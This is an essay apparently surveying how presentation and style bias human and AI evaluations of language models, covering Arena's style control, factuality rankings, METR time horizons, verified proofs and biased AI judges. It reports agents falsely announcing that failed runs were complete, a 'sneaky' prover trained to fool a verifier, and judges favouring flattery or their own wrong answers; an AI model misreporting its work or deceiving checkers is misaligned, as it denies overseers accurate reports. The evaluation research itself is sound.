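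Surprisingly, people preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that they take a wait as a sign that the model is thinking hard, which would fit the costly-signal explanation. But sometimes the model is in fact doing more reasoning, and on Scale's harder prompts, the versions of Claude that reasoned at length before answering beat the versions that did not. Controlling for loading time moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, and may therefore have removed some credit that it had earned with better answers.

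We can't compare Scale's estimates directly with Arena's. Scale does not publish its weights, and it uses the plain difference in tokens, so 20 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. Both sites find a preference for longer and more heavily formatted answers even though they recruit people differently, so the preference is unlikely to be peculiar to Arena's visitors.

### Is a well-presented answer a better answer?

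Surge AI, which sells human-produced data to AI developers, thinks Arena is beyond repair. It argues that visitors skim two answers for a couple of seconds and vote for the more impressive one, so the easiest way for a model to rise in the rankings is to write more, use more formatting and add emojis. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

Surge's 52% disagreement figure is hard to interpret. Surge does not explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or whether it counted ties. Two people choosing answers by coin toss would disagree half the time, so the figure implies that Arena's votes contain no information by Surge's standards. This conflicts with Chiang and colleagues' finding that votes on the site agreed well with those of experts. Many of Arena's comparisons are also between two decent answers, where careful people could reasonably disagree. Surge also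 has a commercial interest, since it sells an alternative to unpaid volunteers.

Its examples are more persuasive than its number. One user asked about cake pans, and the winning answer said that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer pointed out the difference. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has 117.

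Arena holds that presentation is part of what people want from a chatbot. When LMSYS introduced style control, it wrote that with human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it".

That defence works when both answers are correct, but not for the cake pans, where the person wanted to know whether the pans were interchangeable and the winning answer misled them. The dispute therefore depends on how often voters choose the clearer of two good answers and how often they choose a wrong answer that looks better. Surge's two published examples aren't enough to tell. Li and colleagues' analysis of early Arena votes suggests that severe errors lose an answer many votes, while lesser errors lose it hardly any.

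Which ranking to use also depends on the purpose. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers may want the ordinary ranking, since its customers will probably like the same things as Arena's visitors. The style-controlled ranking is better for judging which model is more capable, but it still measures preferences rather than whether answers are correct.

### What the correction can get wrong

Style control relies on votes people happened to cast, not on an experiment that changed only the length of answers. LMSYS acknowledges this and hoped to run randomised trials later. Until someone does, the weight style control gives to length could be too high or too low.

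The formula gives each model its own strength, so the weight on length is estimated mainly from how a model's results vary with the length of its own answers. If a model wins more often when it writes more than usual, the extra text may be padding or useful content. If it is useful, part of the weight on length reflects a preference for substance, and style control will deduct too much from every model that writes at length.

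For example, a model whose answers are typically one unit longer than its rivals' loses about 43 points. If half of the voters' preference for longer answers comes from useful detail, a fair deduction would be about 22 points, so the model loses about 21 too many. The deduction can also be too small. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, their longest answers will include many of their worst. Voters will reject some of these for their content, which makes their preference for length look weaker than it is.

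Arena's formula can't remove the effect of a feature it doesn't measure. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers missed more factual errors when the tone was confident, but none of Arena's four features captures confidence, the right vocabulary or a smooth argument. A developer who knows which features the leaderboard controls for can work on the others.

Style features do not decide most votes by themselves. The blogger ascl1u predicted the winners of 98,000 Arena comparisons from style alone with an AUC of 0.656, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This could overstate the influence of style, because better models may also write longer and tidier answers.

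### Small gaps at the top

A modest bias can change many ranks because the leading models have similar scores. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which made the site's ranking code public, includes an example ranking computed from mid-2025 votes without style control. The models in fourth and ninth place are 12 points apart, so the higher one would win about 52% of the time. A model that gained 43 points from longer answers could pass every model in that range.

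Rankings this close are fragile even without a style bias. Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick showed at the ICLR 2026 conference that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Arena. They looked for the votes whose removal would make the most difference, so losing the same number at random would rarely matter. Careless votes tend to cancel out because they favour different models, but a preference for length favours the same models every time.

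Arena now shows a range beside each model's rank, from the best to the worst rank consistent with the uncertainty in the scores. The range accounts for the chance error that comes from a limited number of votes, but not for the choice of which style features to control for. In Scale's results, that choice alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash between 3rd and 10th place.

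## Does the bias make AI progress look faster or slower than it is?

Style bias can make progress look faster or slower than it is, depending on what is changing. A constant bias would not distort the pace at all. If raters always gave polished answers an extra 40 points, and every model were equally polished, scores would rise just as fast as they would without the bias. The pace looks wrong only when models' style changes, or when raters get better or worse at noticing what has improved. As a formula:

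apparent gain = s × gain in substance + k × gain in style

Here s is the share of the gain in substance that raters notice, and k is the weight they give to style. Suppose an early model gains 1 unit of substance and 3 of style, with s at 0.8 and k at 0.3. The apparent gain is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, which overstates the real gain of 1. Now suppose a later model gains 3 units of substance but none of style, because its predecessor already wrote well, and s has fallen to 0.4. The apparent gain is now only 1.2, so progress seems to have slowed even though the real gain has tripled.

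These numbers are invented, but both situations are realistic. The small models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 gained a lot of style and almost no knowledge, yet crowd workers rated them close to ChatGPT. As for s, Beck and colleagues' participants caught most simple slips but missed most errors that took understanding to spot. Raters will therefore probably notice less of a model's improvement as its remaining mistakes become subtler.

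### Checking the claims that voters don't check

The best evidence that preference scores can overstate progress comes from Arena itself. In July 2026, it added an optional ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of models' statements, which style control does not measure directly.

Arena first takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into separate claims. It keeps only those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. One of its examples is the claim that a function in PyTorch, a programming library, defaults to "none". The default is actually "mean", but few voters would know that or look it up. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims it has already checked.

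The average probability for answer A's claims, p_A, is then compared with the average for B's:

factual result for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p_A − p_B) / τ))

A result of 1 is a clear win for A and 0.5 is a tie. The constant τ sets how large a difference in accuracy must be to count as a clear win, and Arena chose it so that the factual results vary about as much as people's votes do. If τ were 0.1, an answer averaging 0.95 would score 0.73 against one averaging 0.85.

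Finally, Arena looks for one set of model strengths that fits both the votes and the factual results. It minimises

(1 − w) × misfit to votes + w × misfit to factual results

plus a small technical penalty. With w at 0 the ranking depends only on votes, and with w at 1 only on accuracy. Arena set w to 25%, which it says is enough to keep an inaccurate model from the top of the leaderboard without letting an accurate but unhelpful one reach it.

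The study covered more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 battles on the text leaderboard and 40,000 on the search leaderboard. In text battles, 87% of the claims were true, compared with 89% in search battles. Text answers contained five claims on average. If errors were spread evenly and independently, about half of five-claim answers would include at least one false claim (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share is likely to be lower, but there were still many mistakes that voters could miss.

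Preference scores rose over time for nearly every provider, but only OpenAI's factuality rose steadily too. SpaceXAI's recent Grok models also improved in factuality, after a much less accurate earlier series. Google's and Anthropic's factuality stayed about the same over the past year. The Gemini 2.5 series was still Google's most accurate, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was more accurate than any later Opus until version 4.8. For these two companies, the votes alone would have suggested steady improvement, but their models' claims did not become steadily more accurate.

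### How much of the rise is style?

Across models, preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Those losses would occur even without a trade-off between being popular and being right, because when two scores are weakly related, the models at the top of one list are usually closer to the middle of the other.

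The extra votes may have come from improvements other than style, even though factual accuracy stayed flat. A model can get better at code, follow instructions more closely or give more useful advice without making a larger share of true claims, and in 24% of text battles neither answer contained a claim that Arena could check. Newer models may also attempt more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. To tell how much of the gain in votes came from presentation, Arena would have to check whether the more polished answer in individual battles gained votes even when it was less accurate. The study is strong evidence that preference scores can rise without accuracy rising, but weaker evidence about what causes the rise.

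Its measure of accuracy has limits too. The checkers are AI systems, and if they make the same factual mistakes as the model they are checking, or rely on the same unreliable websites, they will pass some of its errors. They also can't detect a gap in an argument, an important omission or an agent's false claim that it ran tests, because they can't look these up on the web.

If only one answer makes checkable claims, the factual result is a tie when those claims are true on the whole, and that answer loses when they are false. An answer that makes no checkable claims can therefore never lose on factuality, however unhelpful it is, and Arena relies on the human votes to penalise it. Averaging can also favour answers that claim less, since an answer with nine true claims and one false one loses to an answer with a single true claim. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*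 (2026) admits that the checking is "very pedantic" and that most people would prefer the longer answer except when the stakes were extremely high.

### Announced successes

Presentation can also inflate evidence of progress other than ratings. When an AI agent finishes a long task, it usually writes a message about what it did. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of automated research, reports a test of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. Anyone who judged the runs by their closing messages would have counted those failures as successes. If a new version failed just as often but wrote more confident closing messages, the same reader would think it had improved.

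Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences and announced the acceptances. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is weak evidence of capability, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that got in. Reviewers at these conferences are also short of time and inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. An AI system that produces well-presented but mediocre papers will therefore have some accepted if enough are submitted.

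### Why ratings can flatten while ability rises

Suppose two models both write well, but the older one gives a good answer to 95% of everyday prompts and the newer one to 99%. If raters spot every bad answer and choose at random when both answers are good or both are bad, the newer model wins 52% of the comparisons. That is a lead of 14 Elo points, even though the newer model fails only a fifth as often.

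Suppose the older model solves 10% of difficult problems and the newer one solves 60%. A rater who could check the answers would choose the newer model 75% of the time, a lead of 191 Elo points. A rater who couldn't check them would see two competent-looking answers and choose each model about half the time.

A preference score might stop rising because the prompts are too easy or because the raters can't judge the hard ones. Neither problem is itself style bias, but both give style more influence over the votes. Harder prompts would help with the first problem and make the second worse.

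There isn't much sign of a general plateau yet, since preference scores were still climbing in mid-2026, according to Arena. But a leaderboard score has no natural unit, so we can't tell from a 30-point rise whether ability rose a little or a lot. To find out, we need tasks whose results we can check.

### Time horizons

METR, the evaluator that had software maintainers review AI patches, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can do. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of mostly software tasks, and METR uses the time their successful attempts take to estimate a human time for each task. Models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human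 time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

This kind of scoring gives no credit for tidy code or a confident summary. People judge only whether a run that passed had cheated, and for that they look for a specific fault rather than rate how impressive the work seems.

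The gains have been large. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

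Ratings of chatbot answers would barely reflect a change like that. A person who asks for a recipe or a letter to a landlord gets a good answer from either generation of model, so they don't find out that the newer one can also do work that would take a programmer three days.

Even experts who follow these figures closely can misjudge them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR measured 27 hours in November, close to her original prediction, though on different tasks.

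### How firm are those numbers?

Verifiable tests can also have too few hard tasks to measure the best models reliably. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set then in use had too few tasks that the best models failed. According to METR (2026), 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only 5 of those 31, with the other times estimated. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours on that set was unreliable.

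The rate of improvement is better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the trend as well.

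Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also not reflect equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By that standard, METR's graph makes some of the early progress look more impressive than it was, and the progress since then less impressive.

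These are all serious problems for anyone who wants to know exactly how capable a model is, but none of them involves style. Timing a programmer incorrectly or having too few long tasks doesn't favour models that write nicely.

### Proofs

Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can check a proof regardless of its style. Every step is written in a formal language, and a program confirms that it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that new mathematical results from an OpenAI system came with proofs that others could check independently. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem that mathematicians had been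 trying to solve for decades.

People still have to make some judgements about a proof, and these don't depend on whether it reads like something a mathematician would write. The program can't confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so mathematicians have to read it. They also decide whether the result is important and who deserves credit. A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

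A single proof is very good evidence that a system can do at least this much, but it is poor evidence about the pace of progress because it doesn't show how many other problems the system tried and failed to solve.

### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the new model was colder and terser, and some said it was worse. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and a week after the launch it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer.

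By the measures above, GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4o, and its 2-hour horizon was far longer. Some people probably underrated it because its manner had changed. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the system that chooses between GPT-5's faster and slower versions had broken for part of launch day, making the model seem much less intelligent than it was. Users who thought it had got worse may have been right about the answers they were getting.

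Others who complained didn't dispute GPT-5's ability. They missed a conversational partner they had grown used to, which is a preference rather than a misjudgement of capability. The people who complained were also not a random sample of users. On Scale AI's leaderboard that September, GPT-5 Chat came first or second with or without style controls, so people comparing unlabelled answers seem to have liked the new model.

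The episode is better evidence of how news of progress spreads than of how raters behave. Someone who judged AI progress from social media that August could easily have thought it had stalled.

### Work that is right but hard to read

Training a model to produce more human-like work can also reduce its ability. DeepSeek trained an early version of its R1 model purely by reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The model became good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to follow and switched between languages. For the released version, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that this reward slightly reduced performance, and that the company kept it because people found the reasoning more readable.

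A rater comparing the two kinds of reasoning would very likely have preferred the readable one, even though the less readable one came from slightly stronger training. If models' most effective reasoning becomes less like ordinary prose, raters who read it will tend to underrate the improvement.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they trained a model on school mathematics with correct answers as the only goal, its solutions became harder for people to check. To fix this, they trained it against a much smaller model, the verifier, which was trained to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. In its "helpful" role, the larger model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct. In its "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct.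 As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method improved legibility, but the model was somewhat less accurate than when trained for correctness alone.

It is often worth giving up some accuracy for answers that users can check. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time, but its users catch only 20% of its mistakes because they can't follow the working. Another is right 90% of the time and explains itself clearly enough for users to catch 80%. The first leaves users with an undetected wrong answer 4% of the time, and the second 2%. I expect most people would want the second model for a tax calculation or a drug dose, and a rater who gives it the higher mark isn't being fooled by style.

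A program that passes thorough tests, or a proof that a computer has verified, is no less correct for being hard to read, so it would be a mistake to count it as weaker evidence of ability. It may still deserve a lower mark as a piece of work, because someone will have to maintain the program, and mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true.

### The charge of mere mimicry

Some critics accept that an AI's output is good but deny that this is evidence of intelligence. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, argues that this argument is old and usually unfair. His main example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry in the 1760s and 1770s. Printers refused to believe that an African woman could have written it, so eighteen prominent citizens questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson dismissed her work anyway. Gilestro says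 the moral situations are not comparable, and he leaves aside whether AI is conscious. He objects to defining real intelligence so that a certain kind of being can't have it, because critics then treat every success as better imitation rather than as evidence of intelligence.

He finds the same pattern when people complain that a language model has only absorbed its training data, though they don't discount a lawyer's knowledge for coming from books.

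The historical example fits less well than he suggests. Jefferson called the poems "below the dignity of criticism", which is a claim about their quality, even if prejudice was behind it. The complaint about training data is also sometimes valid. If a model has already seen a test's questions, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, its score can overstate its ability. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on new questions.

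Critics were right to call the 2023 copies of ChatGPT mimics, and tests of factual knowledge confirmed it. Calling a system a mimic is a reasonable criticism if the critic can name a result that would change their mind. It makes sense to suspect that a polished answer only looks right when nobody has checked it. Once a computer has verified a proof, that suspicion no longer applies, and someone who still calls the proof imitation is no longer talking about what the system can do. People who take that view will underestimate progress, however much the models improve.

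### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

If style-proof tests show rapid gains, those gains may not extend to work that no program can score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended ones. They say most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks.

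Developers can train directly on tasks that a program can score, which is a good reason to expect faster progress on those tasks than on others. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such training is easiest. Consistent with this, METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

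Kapoor and colleagues' own evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on. The researchers gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' human authors reviewed what it wrote and rejected both attempts, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

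Here the bias could run against the AI. The reviewers knew who had written the papers and had spent months on their own approach to the same questions. Their scores for clarity were only 1 and 2 out of 4, and they complained that the writing was dense and that they couldn't tell what mattered. Good research may have lost marks because it was badly written.

The rest of the evidence makes that unlikely. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as real findings, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. Neither decision was close, unlike the comparisons in which a famous name on the wrong passage can change readers' minds. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol,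 failed in much the same ways.

Two papers show that a gap existed in mid-2026, but not that it is growing. Showing growth would require measuring open-ended work repeatedly by the same standard, and the little evidence of this kind is mixed. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the staff found none of the designs useful. It also says that newer models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, which is hard to reconcile with that verdict but suggests improvement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

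*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is widening, using the companies' own figures. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, the horizons people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and it likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, while real work at OpenAI depends on months of context. But a ratio of 33 is strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI.

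### Which claims about progress are exposed?

| Evidence of progress | How style can affect it | Likely error in the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Rising preference scores | Through every vote | Too fast while style improves, too slow once it stops |
| Agents' reports of their own success | Through the wording of the report | Too fast |
| Arena's factuality results | Very little, since AI agents check claims one by one | Unclear, because they leave out most other abilities |
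| Time horizons | Very little, since programs score the work | Too fast if applied to open-ended work |
| Computer-checked proofs | Not at all in the checking | None for the result, but no measure of pace |
| Expert reviews of open-ended work | Through the writing and beliefs about its author | Could go either way |

The claims this bias could distort are mostly about everyday uses of chatbots. If someone says that AI has become much better at giving advice, drafting a strategy or explaining a diagnosis, the evidence is usually that people prefer the new answers. They may be right to prefer them, but advice can't be checked mechanically the way a proof can. Someone who says that progress in these areas has stalled is relying on the same kind of impression.

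## Can better methods of judging remove the effect?

Better methods of judging can reduce style bias, but none removes it completely from open-ended work. Developers most often replace human raters with AI judges, which also favour polished answers, sometimes more than people do. Experiments that change an answer's style at random can measure the bias. Giving raters something to check answers against, or testing the work itself, makes the verdict depend less on style.

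### AI judges like polish too

An AI judge is a language model that replaces a human rater, usually by reading two answers and choosing one. It costs far less than a person and isn't affected by fatigue. Reward models do a similar job during training, so researchers often test the two together.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' preferences with tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation with any of the three. The judges prioritised style over factual accuracy and safety.

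*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models could recognise the correct answer when style favoured the wrong one. The researchers collected a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, most of them written by GPT-4o, and produced each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence correctly saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer wrong version.

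The reward model with the best overall score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the correct answer 89% of the time when that answer was in the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. In the last case, it scored 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Among the 20 best reward models, accuracy in the hardest condition ranged from 33.1% to 69.4%. The model that reached 69.4% scored only 57.5% when style favoured the correct answer, so it seems to have been biased towards plain answers rather than unaffected by style.

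The concise answers to chat prompts were about a tenth as long as the detailed ones, so a judge could reasonably prefer a long answer with one mistake for its extra information. That justification is much weaker in mathematics, where the wrong answers failed to solve the problem.

Newer judges still have the problem. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that both Skywork-Reward-V2, from a later generation of the same series, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. *BiasScope* reports that even powerful judges were wrong more than half the time on JudgeBench-Pro, but that test of robustness to bias is deliberately difficult, and they would do better on ordinary answers.

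### Are they more biased than people?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people and models the same pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. There were 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. As AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Some of this disagreement is noise, because a majority of three people is unreliable when opinion is divided, but noise would not make the models prefer flattery so consistently.

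List formatting was the exception, because people favoured lists about as often as the reward models did.

The reward models seem to have exaggerated patterns in their training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. This preference was slight, and jargon may not have been the reason for it, but the reward models learned a much stronger one.

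*Auditing the Judge*, a larger study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, searched cases where AI judges disagreed with people for features that might explain the judges' choices. The researchers then took cases where judge and people had agreed, rewrote the answers to change one feature, and counted how often the judgement was reversed. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives the figures from the November 2026 preprint. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of judgements on average and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A professional tone reversed 15.4% on average, and jargon 8.3%. In a separate test, changing the length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's judgements.

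Those rates probably overstate the effect of presentation alone. A "comprehensive" list may contain more information than the original, and AI judges sometimes change their choice when only the order of the answers changes. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

An AI judge may favour the same style as a model that shares its training. Arena (2026) reported that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those responses. For example, if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model itself would choose them 68% of the time.

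Some of that preference may be justified, because a strong model's answers are often better and it may correctly rate them higher when people don't. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified preference from bias. Much of the self-preference was for answers that were better. It was harmful when the judge had itself answered the question wrongly, because the judge then tended to favour its own wrong answer.

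Disguising the author helps only up to a point. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers. This may be because, once the styles match, the judge relies more on whether an answer's ideas and reasoning resemble its own.

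Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. It is still sensible to keep the two competing models and their close relatives off the judging panel.

### Do AI judges favour predictable text?

If human raters favour typical text, AI judges might do so even more, because post-training makes their own writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with the OLMo-2 and Zephyr models whose stories they had measured. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories from the other model family. Base models can't reliably follow an instruction to choose, so they measured the probability each judge assigned to "A" or "B" as the next word, averaged over both orders of the stories.

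Post-training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten prompts, but an increase of more than about 5 points is unlikely even for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

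The wording of the question mattered much more. When the researchers asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic check that paired a story with a scrambled copy of itself. One judge preferred the scrambled copy 87% of the time. All the judges passed when asked which story was "better". These are small models with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably handle the word "creative" properly, but anyone using an AI judge can easily run the same check by including some scrambled answers.

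Automatic scoring of images seems to favour typical ones. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, paired an unusual image that matched a request with a more typical image that did not match the request. One request was for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach, while the other showed a cat but got the branch wrong. Widely used automatic scores often favoured the typical image, while people were more likely to choose the correct one.

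### Where AI judges do better than people

AI judges are better than crowd workers at checking facts, at least when they can search the web. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model split long answers into separate claims and look each one up on Google. Its verdicts matched those of crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found the model was right in 76. Using the model also cost less than a twentieth as much as using crowd workers.

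Splitting an answer into claims also removes most of its style, because a claim such as "the court fee is £35" has no headings or confident introduction. Arena uses the same approach for its factuality ranking. Splitting doesn't help evaluators judge the quality of an argument or the usefulness of advice, which depend on how the claims fit together.

Developers can also correct a score for a judge's known mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an example in which the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If a model is right half the time, the judge will report 60% (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). To recover the true figure, the researchers reverse the calculation:

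true accuracy = (reported accuracy − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3)

Without the correction, the judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 90% would look like a rise from 60% to 84%.

Style can make this correction fail if developers use the same error rates for every model. Suppose a new model is still right only half the time, but presents its wrong answers so well that the judge accepts 50% of them. The judge then accepts 70% of all the model's answers, and the formula with the old rates estimates that 67% are right. To avoid this, people have to check a sample of each model's answers and calculate the judge's error rates for that model.

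### Repairing a biased judge

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the worse answer also had the unwanted feature, such as added jargon, to teach them that the feature doesn't make an answer better. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no loss on a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1), but only 3.4 points for length. For lists and flattery it rose by about 4 or 5 points because the training had overcorrected.

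Other methods leave the judge unchanged. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* adds a second model that looks for signs of bias in a verdict and prompts the judge to reconsider. One version raised accuracy by an average of 18.5% in tests of four biases, including a preference for long answers. *Auditing the Judge* estimated the effect of each feature and subtracted it from the judge's preferences. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts that bias had caused.

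The least biased judge may not be the best at checking another model's verdicts. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) had a second model, the auditor, inspect the first one's reasoning before giving the final verdict. Kimi-K2.5 resisted several biases better than any other model when judging alone, but was poor at correcting biased reasoning by Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the four biases, and GLM-5 was the best for the fourth, sycophancy. A developer therefore has to know which bias to expect before choosing an auditor, and can't do that for a bias nobody has identified.

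### Holding length fixed

Length-controlled scoring applies the idea behind Arena's style control to an AI judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* for a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model being tested, the prompt's difficulty and the difference in length between the two answers. They then calculate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

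Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be wordy. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected ranking also agreed better with Arena's, as the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's visitors favour long answers too, so the closer agreement suggests that the AI judge had favoured them even more than people do.

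Controlling for length does not correct for other aspects of style. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation*, examined a dataset of people's comparisons of AI-written descriptions of emotions in video clips. A simple formula that used only the length of each description and which model wrote it predicted people's choices with a score of 65.8. A trained AI judge given the video and audio scored 66.8. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, the formula still scored 64.4.

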